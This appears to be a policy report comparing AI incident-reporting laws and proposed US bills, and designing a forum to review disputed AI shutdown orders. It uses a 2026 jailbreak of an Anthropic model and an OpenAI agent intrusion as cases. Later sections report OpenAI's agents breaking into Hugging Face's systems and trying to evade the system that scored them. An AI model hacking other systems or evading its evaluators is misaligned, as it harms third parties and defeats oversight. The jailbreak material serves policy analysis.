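| Maximum fine | Mostly set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

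The New York fines come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them in December 2025, before the final amendments. The 2028 date comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A $1 million fine would matter little to a company with billions in revenue, so the state laws probably depend more on companies' wish to avoid a public lawsuit.

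### What companies must report

The EU rules define a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

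The final report must analyze the root cause, including what the model produced, what inputs led to it, and how any safeguards failed or how someone got around them. An investigator of a disputed jailbreak would want this information. The company must keep the records it gathers for at least five years. Anthropic has a 30-day limit on keeping customer data, so this rule would help preserve the conversations only if the company treated the event as an incident before deleting them.

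The code also covers near misses, but only as patterns that may be connected to a serious incident. A near miss alone doesn't require a company to file a report.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

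California requires much less information than the European code. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York will require the same items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public can also file reports in both states.

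When the reporting deadline starts matters most for contested incidents. In New York, the period runs from the "determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", according to Hochul's statement on signing the law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that sincerely disputes that an event qualifies would never make that determination, so the period would never start. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves similar room for disagreement. The European code works better for disputed incidents because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

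### Who investigates

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate its own incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later work on the causes. The national regulator has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. The code for general-purpose models also leaves the investigation to the company.

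This is a sensible way to begin, since the company has the logs and the engineers who understand them. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers but keeps them out of its analysis, whereas an EU regulator may see only the company's analysis. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the AI Act more broadly for relying on industry to regulate itself and for dividing enforcement between national regulators and the European Commission's AI Office.

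The AI Office can investigate further. Since July 2026 it alone has supervised most AI systems built on their developer's own general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude app. It can order a company to give it access to these systems, explain them and preserve data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU and question staff, and it can appoint outside experts. A company that refuses may face daily fines of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Commission can also demand information about general-purpose models and order a recall.

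Before the office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. It then publishes the decision, including the parties' names and the main content. It must also publish decisions that make a company's commitments binding or close a case without finding a breach. The company can see much of the file, but outsiders get only the published version of the decision.

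By the five tests, the AI Office is the strongest body in any of these regimes. It is independent of both Anthropic and the US government, though European officials have their own interest in who gets access to American models. It has strong powers to obtain evidence from companies but none over the NSA or the Commerce Department. Its technical competence will depend on recruitment, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and if a national regulator asks the office to look into a company, it has up to four months to say whether it will. In its published decisions, the office would rule on whether a company broke the AI Act, which may leave much of a factual dispute unresolved.

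### The EU scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on general-purpose models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission then decides whether to act.

The panel can raise a qualified alert even if no one has been harmed, so it could in principle raise one about a jailbreak that companies have no duty to report. But the panel can't force a company to hand over prompts or logs. It can only ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission may refuse. The provisions on alerts began to apply in August 2026, so the panel could not have used them in June. In a similar dispute now, an alert might at least prompt someone independent of the parties to examine the evidence.

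### What the states can decide

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, must review the reports developers send it. SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, question engineers or publish a finding about a particular case. New York's office will be able to write rules and, according to Davis Polk, enforce some of the law alongside the state's attorney general. The descriptions of the RAISE Act don't list ruling on conflicting accounts among the office's tasks. According to Perez, state AI laws cover reporting, assessment and disclosure, and give no one the power to halt a system.

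SB 53 offers one indirect way to test a company's account. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. If California's attorney general had thought Anthropic lied about how much Amazon's technique exposed, the state could have sued, and a judge would have had to consider the evidence.

Such a case would be difficult to win. The state would have to show that Anthropic's statement concerned a catastrophic risk, and the law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Because the law applies only to developers, an official who exaggerated the danger to a reporter would not have violated it, and a lawsuit could check Anthropic's claims without checking the government's.

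New York will also leave enforcement to the state. IRMI, which publishes insurance guidance, notes that the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a customer who lost access to a model could not use the Act to obtain the company's records.

### Confidentiality

The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. The Commission's reporting template also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should encourage companies to report, although it protects them less than the US rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits.

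California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Legislators reasoned that publishing the reports could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. This is a fair reason to withhold details of a working attack, but the exemption covers entire reports, including the date and the developer's name. The first yearly summary, due from January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information. So few companies train models this large that even a careful summary may reveal who was involved or be too vague to be useful.

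The state may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In a dispute like the one in June, federal officials could therefore read a company's confidential account while its customers and outside experts could not.

SB 53 has a better rule for the safety documents developers must publish. Developers may redact them, but must describe, as far as security allows, what kind of information they removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for officials would be a considerable improvement, since ONCD withheld all 60 pages of its records on the AI review framework.

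### Defence and national security

The AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because of the word "exclusively", if a company like Anthropic sells Claude to an army, that doesn't exempt the version it sells to the public, but a system used only for choosing targets falls outside the Act.

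California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might prevent a report that the law would otherwise require.

The Minab strike would not have led to a report under either law. The EU law excludes military systems, and the strike took place outside Europe. In California, more than 50 deaths would meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the law also requires that the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or acted without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive said a person approved the strike. Even if that approval was only a formality, the exclusion for federal activity would still apply unless the state showed that the strike was unlawful.

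None of these laws covers an incorrect government order either, even one unrelated to the military, because they impose duties on the companies that make AI systems and some that use them. They did not require Lutnick to report his order to anyone, and no customer could have asked the AI Office to decide whether he was right.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can read the public databases of AI incidents, but they depend largely on news stories and volunteers. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a collection of AI incidents and controversies, both accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

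The database handles disputes mainly by hosting several classification schemes because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme also lets an editor mark the technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential". This distinction is more careful than the OECD monitor's single label, and it would suit a case like Minab. But no scheme covers the whole database, so a researcher can't reliably separate established causes from disputed ones.

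Companies have little reason to contribute to public AI incident databases. No law requires them to, and the databases can't offer the confidentiality that regulators do, because their purpose is to inform the public. A company that described its own failure could help people who wanted to sue it, and would look less safe than a rival that stayed silent. The databases therefore tend to miss incidents that no journalist or user notices.

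Mandatory reports will also miss some incidents, since companies can report only what they know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, first reported 38.3% of incidents. The databases can help by collecting users' complaints, and under the European code, companies should check the databases for incidents they have missed.

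### The June jailbreak under each law

EU rules probably did not require Anthropic to report the jailbreak, because nobody had reported any harm from it. Amazon's finding might have belonged in an update to the safety report that the code requires developers to send to the AI Office for each model. The shutdown did not qualify as a serious incident either, because the government's order caused it and Anthropic could reverse it.

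The jailbreak doesn't fit any of California's four categories of reportable incident. Nobody died or lost control of the model, and Fable did not deceive Anthropic. The jailbreak wouldn't have been reportable under New York's law either, if that law had been in force.

Even if the jailbreak had qualified, the reports would probably have come too late to affect the June 12 order. If Anthropic had recognised the jailbreak as an incident on June 11, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on June 14, the European code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach on June 16, and California's 15-day limit on June 26, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The AI Office or a state agency would have received the company's account in confidence, so the public would have learned nothing from it.

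Another part of SB 53 requires large developers, before releasing a new model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. For Fable, these disclosures could have helped show the public whether anyone outside Anthropic had tested the model, but not whether the government had approved its release.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits the reporting laws more closely, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Perez writes that Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing where they came from, and that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. The European code's five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks might have applied from then. But OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, because the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, even though the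 code covers a model's whole life.

Under California's law, the agents' efforts to evade the system that scored them might count as deceiving their developer. The state would have to decide whether the evasion showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether a test of hacking ability was also a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their outside investigation. If OpenAI also filed a report with California, the state's exemption keeps that report from the public.

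## Designing a forum for disputed AI incidents

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress introduced at least six bills on AI incidents, none of which had become law by early December. Some would make companies report incidents, some would create a body to investigate them, and others would let officials switch off a dangerous model. None clearly requires an independent body to review whether officials were right to switch a model off, which was the check most needed in the June dispute.

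### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, which is preparing comments for the sponsors, explains the bill's emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside a company, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company would get a quick hearing, where the government would have to prove its case.

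Under this bill, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger in writing. The bill also uses California's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Amazon's examples alone would probably not have met it, though an NSA assessment of what the technique could do to harder targets might have.

According to the Canary analysis, no federal official, including the president, could use any other way to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. That limit might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick cited a different risk, that the models would reach foreign military intelligence users.

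The bill also leaves the decision with the department that issued the June order. A new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation, would run the system with no subpoena power or dedicated funding. The hearing would be most useful if the person presiding worked outside the Commerce Department and could order new tests.

Two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that companies would also have to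 build the technical means to slow or shut down their models. The consultation would involve more departments than the June order did, but all of them report to the same president.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would not give the government power to block releases. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, calls it in effect "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". If testing found a security threat, the NSA's director would send the company non-binding guidance. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, would develop the tests that decide which models the law covers. This would give everyone a common set of tests, which officials and Anthropic lacked in June, but there would still be nobody to settle the dispute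 if a company contested the results.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. They also wanted to override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged the Senate to keep state laws and require independent audits. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

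In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus. It plans to bring developers, officials and independent experts together to brief lawmakers soon after security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Such a briefing could let lawmakers compare conflicting accounts within days, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to attend.

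### Investigators and private auditors

The simplest reporting proposal is another of Moran's bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). According to PYMNTS, it would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious within 48 hours. Telling Congress quickly would give people outside the executive branch a dated account before either side had time to revise its story. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST.

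The Canary analysis argues that someone also needs to follow up on reports. The AI Incident Database has roughly 1,600 entries, but the analysis believes that no one with the power to demand answers has investigated an AI incident. That overstates the problem, since the NTSB has investigated crashes involving driver-assistance software, but it seems about right for chatbots and AI agents. The two bills for an investigation board, Markey's and the ROOT CAUSE Act, are meant to fill this gap for hacks and other cyber incidents.

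States could start sooner. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, designed an investigation process for Utah's AI office, which exempts some companies from state rules while it watches how their products perform. In StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, she says she modelled the process on aviation and health care, where investigators look for root causes and leave punishment to others. Companies in the Utah programme would pledge to publish the findings. The state has some bargaining power because the companies want the exemptions, but it could not make the NSA or the Commerce Department hand over evidence.

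The FRONTIER Act would rely more on private auditors. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would each have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the new under secretary. These organisations would judge whether a developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including risks from models it used only internally. They could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, each organisation would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The report would also have to describe any limits the developer had placed on the organisation's access.

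An organisation that already knew Fable's safeguards could probably have repeated Amazon's tests within a few days. But it might have approved those safeguards before the launch, in which case it would have been judging its own work. Another firm, or a panel with no earlier role, should therefore rule on disputes.

Some supporters would go beyond requiring audits and reward companies for passing them. Axios' *Bill spotlight*, republished by the nonprofit Fathom, describes proposals to give companies some legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it would also make a favourable report very valuable to the company paying for it. Industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation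 bill*.

### What Anthropic and others have asked for

Anthropic wants the government to have a legal power to block releases. Axios reported that Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing and audits shortly before the June order, and had said the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. After the order, the company said any such power should belong to a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Perez).

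Amodei had taken this position before the order, so it was more than a reaction to losing market access. But Anthropic also wants the rules to apply equally to its competitors, and it can afford audits that a smaller company could not. Its statements leave open who would decide a disputed case.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. As Mozilla's technology chief, he had an interest in keeping the models available, since the company had used an earlier Mythos model to help fix 271 bugs in Firefox. His list is still a good minimum, and the FRONTIER Act would supply most of it, but not a clearly independent check.

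On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The OECD already has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which it intends as a global benchmark, according to Sidhu and colleagues. If countries used the same form and preserved the same evidence, investigators in one country could check another's work. But because neither proposal includes a body with authority over both governments, investigators could still reach opposite conclusions, as the American and Egyptian investigators of EgyptAir 990 did.

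### A shared measure of severity

A forum could establish every fact about a jailbreak and still be unable to say whether the jailbreak justified an order. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard system for classifying AI incidents, so one company may treat an incident as urgent when another would treat it as routine.

The table applies four criteria to what is publicly known about Amazon's technique. They are the criteria in the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

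| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes users far beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do | Low if Anthropic's comparison is right, but nobody has published a test on harder targets |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks | Unclear. It exposed several vulnerabilities but produced one demonstration of an attack |
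| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little skill or effort | Mixed. The researchers mainly reworded their requests, but using the output took some manual work |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain the technique | Fairly high. Amazon found it within about two days of the release, and Moussouris later described it publicly |

Officials could emphasise the last row and Anthropic the first, and both would be using the scale honestly. Anthropic's proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores. Capability gain should probably count most, because even a technique that everyone knows does little harm if it gives them no new capability.

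But capability gain depends on the comparison chosen. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores low if other available models can already do the same thing. Its score could therefore fall because a competitor released a dangerous model, even though the jailbroken model was no safer. The FRONTIER Act is stricter. It excludes risks from already public information only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have qualified for that exclusion.

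The comparison also needs enough tests. Krikorian cites a British government trial in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos in three. That is some evidence that the models were close, but ten attempts each are too few to show which was better.

Cautious companies will have more jailbreaks, since users can get past a wide safety margin like Fable's without reaching anything dangerous. A company that blocked only clearly harmful requests would have fewer jailbreaks, but more of them would be serious. A forum should therefore score a jailbreak only by what the user obtained.

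The companies drafting the scale have good reason to keep most scores low, since their products could be pulled from the market over a high one. Anthropic's example for the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. This is only an example, but a government that held off until then would be acting too late. However, these companies also know the most about how jailbreaks work, so the scale would be worse without them.

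The forum could invite proposals for a scoring scale from the companies, CNAS and others, publish them for comment and write the final version itself. Before settling on that version, it could test each draft on old jailbreaks with the companies' names removed. The test would expose a scale that gave almost everything a low score. It would be less effective against a subtler bias, because an expert can often tell whose model produced an answer.

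### The main design choices

Perez argues that a law on stopping AI must settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. Of the 40 laws and other instruments he surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies what people must preserve or when a system may restart. A forum would need answers to these questions and several others.

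**Who may bring a case.** Officials would probably not refer their own mistakes, so a company that loses the right to offer a model should have an automatic right to a review. Agencies and congressional committees should be able to refer other incidents, so that a committee could raise a case like Minab. Customers and outside researchers could submit petitions, but the forum should be able to refuse them because it could not examine every complaint. It would also need a rule for combining cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many.

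The duty to preserve evidence should begin automatically as soon as there is an order or a serious incident. It should cover the exact model, its safeguards and their settings, the relevant conversations, and the government's own tests and notes of calls. The company would keep a frozen copy of the model so that it could still repair the live one. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the company would keep conversations that customers expected it to delete. The forum could limit this by preserving only conversations connected to the dispute and requiring its approval before anyone read them.

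**Power to compel evidence.** A subpoena that reached only companies would have uncovered half of the June record, so the forum also needs agencies' test results, messages and witnesses. An administration might refuse to hand over secret files, and suing for them could take months. It would be better if the government's order lapsed when it won't show its evidence to reviewers cleared to see it. The forum also needs whistleblowers, because investigators can't demand a document they don't know exists. The Canary analysis notes that the FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, so an employee could report an incident confidentially but still lose their job for it.

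**Experts and conflicts of interest.** The forum should choose and clear its experts before a dispute begins, because security clearances can take months. The FRONTIER Act would make verification organisations disclose their funding sources, and bar companies and their compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other. The forum could apply the same rules to its experts and exclude anyone who had recently worked for a party, including the agency that issued the order. Engineers from the parties could explain their systems, as they do in NTSB investigations, but should not take part in the analysis.

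**Standard of proof.** Officials cannot wait for proof in a possible emergency, so reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger should be enough to take a model offline for a few days. To keep it offline longer, the government should have to show that the danger is more likely than not. The government should carry this burden because it wants the restriction and may hold evidence the company has never seen. Some real dangers are hard to demonstrate in a week, so the forum would sometimes lift the restriction on a model that later proved harmful.

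**Binding or advisory findings.** The NTSB's record suggests that advice is often enough to get the causes of accidents fixed. But officials could ignore advice, so it would do little for a company whose product was offline. Courts might strike down a panel with power to overrule the president, particularly after the Supreme Court's June decision on dismissing officials. As a compromise, the order could expire if the forum found the evidence insufficient, unless the president personally renewed it and published the reasons. The president would keep the final decision but could not leave it to an unnamed official.

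**Time limits.** The FRONTIER Act's provisional period of 45 days is more than twice as long as the June order lasted. A forum should give a first ruling in about ten days and a full report within a few months. Experts could work faster if they already knew the model. Helen Toner suggested to Axios that someone should regularly assess each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter, so that less depends on rushed checks before a release. Those assessments would give the forum earlier results to compare with a disputed one.

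**What to publish.** The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, requires companies to explain and justify what they redact from their safety documents. The forum should require the same of officials and, as the privacy board did, state whether their redactions affect its conclusions.

### A hypothetical review of the June order

The following hypothetical timetable assumes that Congress had created such a forum before June 2026, with cleared experts ready to start, and that everything else happened as it did.

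| Date | What would happen | Which dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Lutnick's order takes effect at once. The company and the government must preserve the evidence. | When the formal order arrived, what it covered and how long Anthropic had to comply |
| June 13 | Commerce gives Anthropic its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The forum gets the same document and a list of the evidence. | Whether officials were relying on the jailbreak, concerns about Anthropic's partners or both |
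| June 13 to 19 | Three experts repeat Amazon's tests on the preserved version of Fable and on other models, then try harder targets. They also read the results from CAISI and the NSA. | Whether the technique got past the safeguards, whether other models could do the same and what CAISI had concluded |
| June 15 to 19 | An investigator interviews the people on the calls and reads telephone records and correspondence from before the launch. | Whether any agency had approved the release, what officials asked for on June 12 and whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw |
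| June 22 | The forum publishes a redacted ruling. | Whether the evidence justified keeping each model offline |

The written reasons would record what officials said they believed on June 13. They might not be the real reasons, but officials would find it harder to give different ones later. If Commerce named only the jailbreak, for example, it would have to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5.

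The tests could disprove Anthropic's main technical claim more easily than they could prove it. If the experts used Amazon's technique to make Fable solve a problem that otherwise only Mythos could solve, the claim would be false. If they failed after a week, the claim would look much stronger, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed. The ruling should include how many attempts they made and on what kinds of target.

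The interviews might not settle everything about the calls, since two people can honestly remember a conversation differently. If their accounts differ, the forum should publish both and say which one the messages from that day support.

The suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos would probably still be unresolved on June 22, even if members with security clearances could compare the intelligence with Anthropic's access logs. The forum could rule on Mythos separately or extend that part of the order for a fixed period.

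If the experts had agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak and found nothing in the NSA's files to change their minds, Fable would have returned about eight days sooner than it did, unless the president had renewed the order. If they had agreed with officials, Fable would have stayed offline, and the security experts who signed the open letter could have examined a reasoned finding. In either case, the published test results would have helped other developers decide how strict to make their own safeguards.

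### Objections

One objection to this design is that officials who expected a public ruling against them might hesitate in an emergency. Review could not delay the order itself, because the order takes effect before anyone reviews it. But hesitation would be a serious problem, since failing to stop a harmful system may be a more common mistake than stopping one unnecessarily. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Many of those systems may not have needed stopping, so the figure doesn't show how often hesitation does harm. Review would also take time from engineers and officials trying to fix the problem.

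A forum would also increase the risk of leaks, because more people would see a working jailbreak and secret test results. The experts could work on secure premises and leave without notes, conditions the FRONTIER Act would let companies impose on their auditors. The forum would not need its own copy of a model, which would be far more valuable to a thief than a prompt. Tests on rival models would be harder to keep secret, because prompts sent to OpenAI's or Google's ordinary service would end up in a competitor's logs. Those companies would have to provide a private version. Even then, the government might consider some intelligence too sensitive for the panel and let an order lapse rather than share it.

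Industry could gain influence over the forum through money and future jobs. Congress could fund the forum from a fee on all large developers, and the forum could assign experts to cases at random so that no company could choose its reviewer. The forum could also refuse donations from AI companies, as Fathom does. These measures address direct payments better than future jobs, because a young researcher who reviews cases may want to work for Anthropic or OpenAI in three years. A long ban on joining a reviewed company would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but would also discourage good people from serving. The government could also capture the forum by appointing loyal members or dismissing critical ones.

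Some people would object to unelected experts deciding how much danger a country accepts. Connor Leahy argues that authority over AI belongs with government. A forum could leave decisions about acceptable danger to politicians and rule only on factual questions, such as whether a jailbreak gave users new abilities. The president could still renew an order and answer to voters for doing so. In practice, the two kinds of question are hard to separate, because deciding how high a jailbreak should score involves a judgement about acceptable risk. A president who overruled the experts would also suffer politically, even if the experts were wrong. A president who didn't mind the criticism could renew every order, and the forum would then achieve little beyond publishing the facts.

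The shortage of neutral experts is probably the hardest problem. A single case might need only three or four people, whom the forum could borrow from universities, banks, security firms and allied governments' testing bodies. But many of those who know Mythos best learned about it as Anthropic's partners. Others depend on AI companies for early access or computing power. Anthropic has offered the government technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing, which would make the tests better but leave the testers relying on a company they might have to judge. Congress could fund public computing and training for more specialists, but that would take years. Even a well-staffed panel could have struggled in the summer of 2026, because it might still have been writing its full report on Fable when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
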